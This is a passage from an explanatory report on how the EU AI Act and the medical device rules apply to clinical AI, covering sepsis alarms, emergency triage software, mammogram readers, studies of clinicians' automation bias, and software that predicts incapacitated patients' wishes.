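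Suppose a maker tests its alarm on records that include 400 patients with sepsis, 300 from a majority ethnic group and 100 from a minority.

| Group | Patients with sepsis | Caught by the alarm | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 300 | 195 | 65% |
| Minority | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 400 | 245 | 61% |

The alarm catches 61% of cases overall but misses half of the minority's cases. The 15-point gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 26 points. Without the ethnicity data, the maker would have seen only the overall figure in the bottom row.

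Article 4a allows the maker to use those data only where strictly necessary and only if it meets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job. If a hospital can supply anonymised records that still show the ethnic group, the maker must use those.
2. The maker limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation.
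3. Only authorised people have access, and the maker documents that access.
4. No other party receives or can see the data.
5. The maker deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of their retention period if that comes sooner.
6. The maker's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The maker might then find that minority patients had fewer early blood tests, which gave the model less data about them. It could collect better records, retrain the model, confirm that the gap had closed and then delete the ethnicity data. Article 4a would not cover a model that always needs each patient's ethnicity as an input, because the permission ends once the bias is corrected.

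Tuttle and colleagues report a sensitivity of 63.1% for White patients and 59.7% for Black patients, and judge the model's performance similar across racial groups. But only 77 Black patients in their sample had sepsis. A rough calculation from their counts gives a confidence interval for the difference from about 8 points in favour of Black patients to 15 points against them, so the study could easily have missed a gap as large as 10 points. Makers need more data on small groups to detect such gaps, which is in tension with the rule that they may use only what is strictly necessary.

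The same model caught 67.1% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35.2% in those under 34. Age is not a special category of data, so the maker could have checked this without relying on Article 4a. Yet the model was better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it among the young (AUC 0.87) than among the old (0.75). Young patients seldom develop sepsis and seldom score high, so a single alert threshold misses a larger share of their cases. A lower threshold for the young would catch more cases but produce more false alarms. Article 10 covers bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but it gives no formula for when a gap in sensitivity amounts to such bias.

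Makers can use Article 4a before 2028, because Recital 9 of the Omnibus makes the legal basis available early so that they can prepare. The article also allows, but does not require, hospitals to process such data for their own bias checks under the same conditions.

### Documentation, logs and instructions (Articles 11 to 13)

The device rules already require a technical file that describes the software's design and architecture, how it processes data and how the maker controls its risks. Article 11 of the AI Act requires more detail on the data, the main design choices, the computing resources and the test results, all in a single file. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

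The plan for local training would be the most important part of the file for version 2 of Epic's model. A change that affects compliance and was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment is a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. Retraining the model at every hospital could count as one. MDCG 2025-6 explains that the maker of a system that keeps learning can avoid a new assessment by describing future changes and how it will check them, so that the notified body can approve the plan at the outset. The same approach should work for a model that hospitals train once before switching it on, because the Act's definition excludes any change foreseen in the first assessment.

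Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. These logs make it possible to trace how the system behaved, while the device rules use a unique identifier to trace where a device is. For a sepsis alarm, useful logs would contain each score, the data behind it, the time of each alert and whether someone silenced it. Article 12 specifies the purposes of the logs but sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems.

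The Michigan researchers had to combine logs with patient records to find that Epic's model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, because the logs record the model's scores but not which patients developed sepsis. A maker can do the same only if hospitals share what happened to their patients.

Under the device rules, the instructions for use must already explain a device's purpose, performance and limits. Article 13 requires them to state the level of accuracy, how the maker measured it, what circumstances can reduce it and, when appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. For example, Epic advises that version 2's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no complete blood count result yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that window, so a hospital unaware of this limit would expect warnings that the software could not reliably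 give.

If Epic had published its definition of sepsis next to its AUC, a careful hospital might have spotted the problem before buying. Article 13 makes such a check possible but does not ensure that anyone does it. Dutta and colleagues say that Epic's customers can already get full details of how version 2 was developed. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

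### Human oversight (Article 14)

The device rules require makers to reduce use errors as far as possible, taking account of users' knowledge and training. Article 14 of the AI Act adds that people must be able to supervise the system effectively while it runs. The maker must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or override that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. OpenRegulatory warns makers that a stop button alone is not enough for oversight.

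For a sepsis alarm, the maker might show the vital signs that raised the score, let nurses dismiss an alert by giving a reason, and tell staff how often alerts are wrong. These measures help with false alarms but do little about missed cases, since a nurse cannot override an alert that never appears. An alarm can even make staff more likely to miss sepsis if they take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well. Article 14's human oversight requirements would therefore have done little about the 1,709 cases that Epic's model missed.

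### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

The device rules require a device to perform as its maker intends and require clinical evidence that it does. Article 15 of the AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life, but sets no figure for any of them. The maker must declare the system's accuracy and the measure used, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks.

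Without an agreed benchmark, a maker can honestly declare widely different figures. Using Dutta and colleagues' data, it could declare an AUC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same model and the same patients, depending on the definition of sepsis. Using Tuttle and colleagues' data, it could declare 0.86 or 0.62, depending on whether it counted patients or predictions. A declared AUC is therefore of little use unless the maker also states the definition, the time window and the unit of counting. A notified body would have caught Epic's first model under Article 15 only if it had insisted on a definition that matters to clinicians.

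Robustness is the system's ability to handle errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings, such as missing laboratory results or a temperature mistyped by a nurse. If the system continues to learn in use, the maker must also control feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs.

The cybersecurity requirements in the device rules already cover unauthorised access and the protection of data. The AI Act also requires protection against attacks specific to AI, including deliberate corruption of training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. The Omnibus offers a simpler way to comply for products that satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. The maker of a sepsis alarm cannot use it, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices.

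### Quality management, monitoring and incidents (Articles 17, 72 and 73)

Device makers already need a quality management system, which is the set of written procedures by which a company designs, checks and corrects its products. Article 17 of the AI Act lists thirteen aspects that these procedures must cover for a high-risk AI system, including data management, testing, incident reporting and who on the staff is responsible for what. Makers can add these to their existing quality management system, and the Omnibus lets more small companies meet some of them in a simplified way. Good procedures would have made a named person answerable for Epic's definition of sepsis, though they would not have corrected it.

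The monitoring required by Article 72 would have had the best chance of catching the failure after the sale. The device rules require a maker to collect and analyse information about its device in use, including complaints and adverse events. Article 72 also requires the maker of an AI system to actively and systematically gather data on its performance, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI. The maker must use this data to check that the system still complies with the Act's requirements. A maker that regularly compared its scores with actual diagnoses at a few hospitals would have noticed the 33% sensitivity long before outside researchers published it three years after the launch. Under Article 20, a maker with reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

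The quality of this monitoring will depend on each maker's plan. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for it. The Omnibus replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, partly to let companies adapt the monitoring to their own organisation. A company could then choose indicators that make its product look good, unless its notified body objects.

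Under Article 73(10) of the AI Act, providers of medical devices have to report only serious incidents that involve a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, because the device rules already have a reporting system for deaths and injuries. Most other providers must also report incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them.

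If a patient dies after a sepsis alarm fails to sound, the maker must report the death under the device rules. If the alarm misses cases in one ethnic group far more often than in others, the maker may also have to report under Article 73, on the ground of discrimination. A single missed case is unlikely to lead to either report, because the doctors missed it too and may attribute the death to the illness without suspecting the software. Low sensitivity shows up in statistics on thousands of patients, which fall under Article 72.

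### One conformity assessment

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the maker follows the assessment procedure in the device rules, and the notified body checks the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 as part of it. The maker therefore does not need a separate certificate under the AI Act. The Omnibus made clear that this assessment also covers the quality management system under Article 17.

The AI Act gives the notified body some powers that matter for a case like Epic's. Under Annex VII, it can obtain full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires it. If the maker's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run suitable tests itself. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model. A notified body that used these powers could have compared Epic's billing codes with patients' records and found the mismatch before the sale.

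The notified body may not have examined the sepsis alarm's own documentation. MDCG 2025-6 confirms that the sampling rules for medical devices still apply. Before issuing a certificate, the notified body examines the documentation of at least one representative device in each generic group for class IIb, and at least one in each broader category for class IIa. A company with a single product can expect a full review of it, but a large company's sepsis alarm might be certified based on a related product's documentation.

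Notified bodies also have to qualify for this work. Those already designated under the device rules may assess AI requirements for the time being, if their designation covered certain points of independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 of the Omnibus describes their interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it ends at about the same time. The duties for medical devices begin six months later. Article 43(3) does not settle whether a body that has applied on time may continue while it waits for a decision. If it may not, slow national authorities could leave makers with few bodies able to certify their devices in the summer of 2028.

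A new Annex XIV sorts these designations by product and technology. To assess a sepsis alarm like Epic's, a body would probably need the code for AI under the Medical Devices Regulation and the code for machine learning on structured data, such as tables of vital signs and laboratory results. Assessing software that reads mammograms would come under a separate code for images.

### Harmonised standards

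Terms such as "sufficiently representative" and "appropriate level of accuracy" give an engineer little guidance. Harmonised standards are meant to turn them into procedures and tests. The only one published by October 2026 covers quality management and can help a maker comply with Article 17. Epic's model failed on data, accuracy and the choice of test, and this standard does not settle those questions.

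A standard on data and bias is still in development. A finished standard gives a maker the presumption of conformity only after the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that would cover the AI Act and the product laws together, and to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two sets of procedures.

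A general standard on accuracy is unlikely to specify which definition of sepsis to use or how many false alerts a ward can tolerate. The maker will still have to answer these clinical questions in its clinical evaluation under the device rules. Following harmonised standards lets makers of some products do without a notified body, but the device rules do not allow this for devices in class IIa or higher.

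### Alarms already on sale

Like any other high-risk device, a sepsis alarm is exempt under Article 111(2) if its maker sold the first unit before 2 August 2028, until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers units of the same design sold after the deadline, because Recital 39 of the Omnibus overrides the stricter reading in MDCG 2025-6, under which each unit counted separately.

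The effect on sepsis alarms could be large, because old models tend to stay in use. More than 100 organisations were still running the first version of Epic's sepsis model four years after the Michigan study.

Moving from version 1 to version 2 would end the exemption, because replacing a regression with an ensemble of decision trees is a significant change by any reasonable reading. Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen would not end it, but the changes makers carry out most often, such as retraining on recent patients, adding a laboratory value or moving the alert threshold, are harder to classify. Recital 39 refers to a design that "remains unchanged", which favours a strict reading, while Article 111(2) itself requires a "significant" change. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, makers have a reason to leave an outdated model alone, because improving it may trigger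 the full set of duties.

For alarms meant for public authorities, the exemption ends in any case on 2 August 2030.

### Fines

Member states set the penalties for breaches of the AI Act, within limits in Article 99. A provider that fails in its duties for a high-risk system risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. A provider that gives incorrect or misleading information to a notified body or an authority risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The largest fines, up to €35 million or 7%, are for banned practices.

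The maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this treatment to somewhat larger firms, which it calls small mid-caps. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million would face a fine of at most €600,000 for breaching a provider's duties. The device rules, by contrast, leave the amount of any fine to the member states.

These fines punish breaches of duty, and a low AUC is not in itself a breach. A maker could lawfully sell a mediocre alarm if it chose a defensible definition of sepsis, tested the alarm against it, declared the result and monitored the product. It could no longer do so lawfully if it knew from its own monitoring that the alarm missed two-thirds of cases and kept the old figure in its instructions.

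## Software that ranks emergency patients: listed uses and the hospital's duties

In an emergency department, a triage nurse judges how long each patient can safely wait, so patients are not always treated in order of arrival. Software can propose a ranking based on patients' ages, symptoms and vital signs. Suppose a public hospital buys such a program. The nurse sees the ranking on a screen and may change it.

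Annex III of the AI Act lists emergency patient triage, so software that ranks emergency patients can be high-risk even if it is not a medical device. The annex has eight areas and covers only the uses listed in each. The two uses that matter most in health care are both in point 5, on essential services. Point 5(d) covers emergency calls and triage, and point 5(a) covers decisions by public authorities on who may receive benefits and services, including healthcare.

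### What the two points cover

Point 5(d) is awkwardly worded because it combines the dispatching of ambulances with "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The European Commission's draft guidelines on Annex III, from May 2026, interpret it as covering AI that dispatches triage systems, even though triage systems are not dispatched. The draft's examples are clearer and include AI that prioritises patients in an emergency department.

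Point 5(a) applies only to systems used by a public authority or on its behalf. The Act doesn't define "public authority", so the draft uses a test from the EU's Court of Justice. The test includes public-law bodies that the state set up and that only the state can dissolve. Many public hospitals would probably meet it. A private clinic would come under point 5(a) if an authority had delegated the decision to it. Point 5(d) has no such condition, so a triage program is a listed use in a private hospital too.

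The table gives some of the health examples from the European Commission's *Essential Services*, an online version of the draft's examples for point 5.

| Software | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks patients in an emergency department | High-risk, 5(d) | Sets priorities |
| Picks out life-threatening emergencies among waiting calls | High-risk, 5(d) | Classifies calls, even though a person decides |
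| Transcribes unclear emergency calls and identifies keywords | Not listed | Does not evaluate the call |
| Estimates healing time to plan the use of beds | Not listed | Not one of the named purposes |
| Shows rescuers where casualties are and their temperature | Listed but exempt | Presents facts without ranking anyone |
| Shares out limited home-care hours | High-risk, 5(a) | Affects access to essential care |
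| Invites people to screening after checking their eligibility | High-risk, 5(a) | Evaluates eligibility for a healthcare service |
| Identifies people who need preventive care | Not listed | Does not decide eligibility, provided nobody uses the results to prioritise or exclude |
| Summarises medical reports for an official deciding on benefits | Listed but exempt | The official must review the relevant information |

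Some listed uses differ only slightly from unlisted ones. A program that transcribes an emergency call and identifies keywords is not listed, but one that detects keywords that may indicate a medical emergency is high-risk. A change as small as showing the word "unconscious" in red could arguably make the first program high-risk.

The draft is not binding, and the final version won't be either. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the draft has no formal timetable for adoption but is the most informative guide so far to how authorities will apply the Act.

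### The exemptions and the bar on profiling

The nurse's power to change the ranking does not take the program out of Annex III. In the draft's view, human involvement cannot change the purpose of a system, so it has no effect on whether the use is listed. It matters only as evidence for one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3), which cover a system whose provider intends it to:

1. perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
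2. improve the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by polishing the language of a report;
3. detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
4. prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

Meeting one condition is enough, but the draft interprets all four narrowly. A system that scores or ranks the data it receives is unlikely to be doing only a narrow procedural task, and one that makes a specific recommendation about a case is doing more than preparing for the decision. The triage program ranks patients and makes recommendations about each of them, so it meets neither of these two conditions.

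Even if the software met one of the conditions for an exemption, the last part of Article 6(3) would rule one out, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, and the draft divides it into three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its purpose is to evaluate personal aspects of someone, which include health. A program that uses a named patient's pulse and blood pressure to estimate how urgently they need a doctor meets all three.

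Sorting people by a plain fact such as age is not necessarily profiling, because profiling involves a prediction or a judgment. A screen that lists patients by arrival time would therefore not count as profiling. Software that summarises medical reports is harder to classify. The draft exempts it without discussing profiling, but selecting what matters about a person's health for a summary comes close to evaluating that person's health.

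Under Article 6(4), the provider of an exempt system must still document its reasoning for the exemption before the system goes on sale and give this documentation to the authorities on request. It must also register the system in an EU database. EU legislators kept the registration requirement in the Omnibus but reduced the information providers must submit. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) adds that customers will not buy a system if they disagree with the provider's classification.

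Hospital software often combines several functions. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* concludes from the draft that one module with a listed use makes the entire system high-risk. But the draft excludes components that are separable, enter service independently and do not contribute to the listed purpose. A bed planner sold alongside the triage module could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, but a module that summarises patients' records and feeds the summaries into the ranking could not, because it contributes to the listed purpose.

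### A triage tool that is also a medical device

The draft's example of a listed triage system prioritises patients "without performing clinical assessment" or diagnostic functions. Few useful products will fit that description, because it is hard to judge urgency without assessing the patient. A program that orders the queue by waiting time and by the triage category a nurse has already assigned might fit. A program that works from vital signs predicts how a patient's condition will develop, so it is a medical device in class IIa or higher and also becomes high-risk by the product route.

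The two routes have different conformity assessments. For listed uses other than biometrics, Article 43(2) lets the provider check its own compliance without a notified body. Providers of medical devices follow the procedure in the device rules. The Omnibus settled the overlap in the last paragraph of Article 43(3), under which a system covered by both a Section A product law and Annex III follows the product law's procedure. A class IIa triage tool therefore needs a notified body.

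| Triage tool | High-risk by | Who assesses conformity | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a medical device | Listed-use route | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Class I device with no need for a notified body | Listed-use route | Provider, under the MDR procedure | 2 December 2027 |
| Class IIa device or higher | Both routes | Notified body | Unclear: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
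| Device that a hospital makes for its own use | Listed-use route | Hospital | 2 December 2027 |

A hospital that builds its own triage tool takes on a provider's full duties, because Annex III still applies even though the product route does not cover the tool. A mammogram reader that a hospital builds for itself, by contrast, is not subject to the high-risk duties. The MDR has no assessment procedure for devices a hospital builds for itself that Article 43(3) could refer to, so the hospital would presumably use the self-assessment in Article 43(2) for its triage tool.

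The date in the third row is unsettled because the Omnibus sets one date for systems classified under Article 6(2) and a later one for those classified under Article 6(1), with no rule for a system classified under both. The draft guidelines support the later date because they classify triage tools under Article 6(1) if the tools meet its conditions, and under Article 6(2) if Article 6(1) "is not applicable". The later date would also give notified bodies more time to prepare.

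The Act's wording favours the earlier date, December 2027. Article 6(2) makes Annex III systems high-risk "in addition to" those under Article 6(1), with no exception for devices. Article 43(3) also implies that one system can belong to both groups. This wording carries more weight than guidelines, which cannot remove a classification that the Act makes, so a cautious maker would prepare for the earlier date.

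Which of the two dates applies, eight months apart, could have effects that last for years. If a maker sells its first unit in March 2028, the exemption for systems already on sale covers the tool only if the later date applies. The exemption also covers the hospital, because Article 111(2) applies to "operators", which Article 3 defines to include deployers.

### The hospital's duties under Article 26

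The hospital that buys the triage tool is its deployer. Most of the duties in Article 26 apply to deployers of any high-risk AI system, whichever route made it high-risk. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act shows what the hospital must do:

- Use the tool according to the provider's instructions. If these exclude children, the hospital cannot use it to rank them.
- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior nurse whom a manager rebukes for overriding the ranking does not have the authority.
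- Make sure that the data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. Blood pressure readings from a faulty monitor would be a problem.
- Monitor the tool. If it may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, the hospital must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend its use.
- Report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.
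- Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Tell staff and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk system to which workers will be subject.
- Use the provider's information for the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires when data processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

A hospital can meet its duty to suspend a triage program only if its nurses can still rank patients without it, even on a busy winter night.

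Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied to every AI system since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support the development of that literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. Legislators relaxed the requirement to reduce the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones.

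The change makes little difference to the people who oversee the triage tool, because Article 26 still requires them to be competent and trained. It matters more for other staff and for AI that is not high-risk. For example, a hospital that offers a short course on its appointment software has probably done enough, even if few people attend.

### Protections that apply only to listed uses

Four other provisions help patients, or people acting for them, find out about an AI system and challenge its use. All four apply only to listed uses.

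| Protection | Systems covered | Triage tool | Mammogram reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | High-risk systems "referred to in Article 6(2)" | Yes | No |
| Telling people that they are subject to the system (Article 26(11)) | High-risk systems "referred to in Annex III" | Yes | No |
| Registration in the EU database (Article 49) | High-risk systems "listed in Annex III" | Yes | No |
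| Explanation of an individual decision (Article 86) | High-risk systems "listed in Annex III" | Yes | No |

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies and from private organisations that provide public services. Before first using the triage tool, the hospital must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool is likely to affect, and what specific harms they face. It must also describe how staff will oversee the tool and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how patients can complain. A useful assessment might note that frail older people can have a serious infection without a high fever, or that patients who do not speak the local language may struggle to describe their symptoms. The hospital sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Under the Omnibus, it may refer to parts of its data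 protection impact assessment instead of repeating them.

Article 26(11) requires the deployer of a listed system that makes, or helps to make, decisions about people to tell them that the system is being used on them. The Act does not specify how, so a notice in the waiting room might be enough.

Article 49 requires the provider to register the system in the EU database before it goes on sale. A deployer that is a public authority must also register its use, and may not use a listed system that is missing from the database. Because the database is largely public, a patients' group could look up which public hospitals use software to rank patients.

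Article 86 allows a person to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies if the deployer based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A man who waited five hours with a heart attack because the program ranked him low and the nurse accepted the ranking would have a good case for an explanation, but Article 86 would not entitle him to compensation.

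Articles 49 and 86 are outside the three parts of the Act that the Omnibus postponed, so formally they already apply. They have no practical effect yet because the classification rules in Article 6 do not apply to listed uses until December 2027.

The differences in wording matter when a triage tool is also a medical device. If the product route displaced the listed-use route, as the draft guidelines seem to suggest, the hospital could argue that Article 27 no longer applied, because it refers to Article 6(2). The other three provisions refer to Annex III, where the tool would still be listed.

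### The patient whose scan is read by AI

A woman goes for breast screening at a public clinic that uses software like Transpara. The software is high-risk by the product route. From August 2028, its maker must meet the duties on data, accuracy and monitoring, and the clinic must assign competent staff to oversee it. But because reading mammograms is not a listed use, the AI Act does not require the clinic to tell her that AI examined her images, assess the effect on her fundamental rights or register its use of the software. If the software misses her cancer and the radiologist agrees with it, Article 86 gives her no right to an explanation.

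The rules may protect her better in the decision to invite her for screening. If the health authority used AI to check whether she was eligible, the draft guidelines would treat that as a listed use under point 5(a). She would be entitled to know that software had helped decide whether to invite her, but not that software had looked for her tumour.

The legal scholar Hannah van Kolfschooten argued in *EU regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022) that the Commission had paid limited attention in its original proposal to the particular risks that AI poses to patients' rights, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and opaque decisions. The final Act added the fundamental rights impact assessment and the right to an explanation, but limited both to listed uses, so her objection still applies to most diagnostic software.

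Defenders of this division can reply that two other sets of rules already cover medical devices. The device rules require clinical evidence, a notified body's certificate for the higher classes, and reports of serious incidents. The GDPR governs patients' data and gives patients rights against the hospital. On this view, Annex III adds safeguards where no product law protects people, as in decisions on benefits.

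The reply is strongest for impact assessments. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment for large-scale processing of health data, which would normally include a screening programme, and the assessment must consider risks to people's rights and freedoms. However, it does not routinely go to the market surveillance authority. The reply works only partly for registration, because the EU's device database can show that a product exists and who certified it, but not which clinics use it.

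The reply is weakest on notice and explanation. The MDR's specific duties to inform patients mainly concern implants. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but its rules on such decisions cover only those made solely by automated means. These rules normally don't apply if a radiologist also reads the mammogram.

The Court of Justice has broadened those rules somewhat. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could argue that a radiologist who nearly always follows the software is like that lender, but she would have to prove it. Her case would be much easier if the clinic used Vara's software to clear normal mammograms without a radiologist. EU law therefore gives her a better claim to an explanation when no doctor was involved than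 when a doctor agreed with the software's mistake. National law on informing patients may cover cases where EU law does not, but it differs between member states.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

If the clinic does not tell the woman about the software, the radiologist is best placed to notice its mistake. The AI Act requires the provider to design the system for human oversight and the hospital to assign people to carry it out. But experiments suggest that clinicians miss many of the errors they are supposed to catch.

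Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, and showed them suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

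| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 later cases, probably far more often than a good product errs, and the radiologists were not treating real patients. The experiment also did not measure how well they would have graded the same images alone. It therefore shows that wrong advice pulls readers towards error, but not that AI makes them worse overall. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI support caught a larger share of cancers than those without it.

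In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy when an AI model gave biased advice. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. A normal model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced it, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI. Some of these explanations should have exposed the bias, since they highlighted areas of the image unrelated to the diagnosis.

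Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each reviewed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given unaltered advice. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect, but it did not remove it. Twenty hours is also more training than many hospitals are likely to offer under the weakened Article 4.

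Clinicians may also lose the skills they need to disagree with the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

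The study was observational, and lost skill is only one possible explanation. The centres' total rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382 in the later period, 734 of them with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection with AI was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% before the software arrived, which suggests that something else had changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill.

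The nurse's power to override the triage tool and the hospital's duty to suspend it both depend on staff being able to rank patients without it. Article 26 does not explicitly require hospitals to maintain that ability. A hospital could do so by having nurses rank some patients before they see the software's answer, which would also show how often the nurses and the software disagree.

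## Software that predicts an incapacitated patient's wishes

A decision surrogate is software that tries to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Suppose a 74-year-old woman has a severe stroke, does not regain consciousness and has left no instructions. Her heart may stop, and if doctors restart it, she will probably survive but be unable to speak or live alone. A decision surrogate would try to estimate whether she would accept that life, whereas mammogram readers, sepsis alarms and triage tools estimate something about a patient's body. Legislators wrote the device rules and Annex III of the AI Act with other products in mind, and it is unclear whether either covers such software.

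### Substituted judgment and best interests

*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes the order of standards that many western countries follow. An advance directive, in which people record the treatments they would accept or refuse, comes first. If there is none, the patient's representative applies substituted judgment and makes the decision the patient would have made. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do that, the representative applies the best-interests standard and chooses the option that would do the patient the most good. If an emergency leaves no time to find a representative, the doctors act in the patient's best interests, according to TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025).

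In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) divide substituted judgment into a factual question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if able, and the claim is that doctors ought to act on the answer. A decision surrogate can help only with the factual question. It has nothing to reconstruct for a newborn or for an adult who never had the capacity to decide, so the patient's best interests govern those cases.

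*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that a patient's preferences matter under both standards, so the two often lead to the same treatment. They lead to different decisions when a patient would have refused treatment that would probably help. If the woman had often said she would rather die than live in a nursing home, substituted judgment could favour letting her die, while a doctor who looked only at her prospects might favour treatment.

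### How often relatives guess correctly

Researchers usually test representatives by asking a person who can still decide what they would want in a hypothetical illness, and separately asking a relative to predict the answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 such studies in 2006 and report the pooled result in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and representatives, the representatives were right about 68% of the time. Representatives chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin whom the law would appoint, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

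*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* later reported a similar median agreement of 71% for patients with dementia or other cognitive impairment, with half the results between 64% and 75%.

These percentages can overstate how well relatives predict patients' wishes. In a study of 200 pairs, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports that relatives were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so answering yes for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time. The relatives recognised only one of the five patients who would have refused. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.18 for this question and lower for the study's three others. Anyone comparing software with relatives therefore needs to know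 how many patients gave the more common answer.

The evidence is mixed on whether relatives predict a patient's wishes more accurately when the family has discussed them in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit in the pooled studies, but one of the dementia studies linked earlier discussion to markedly higher accuracy. According to *I Wish I Knew*, discussion seems mainly to make relatives less likely to answer that they do not know, which could make them more confident but no more accurate.

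People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. A relative or a program could therefore be exactly right about what the woman wanted two years ago and still be wrong about what she would want now.

### Three designs

The oldest design is the population-based patient preference predictor. Its roots go back to 2007, but *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler, who published it in 2014. It would work in four steps:

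1. Researchers survey a large number of people about the treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations, and record their age, gender, religion, education, health and general attitudes.
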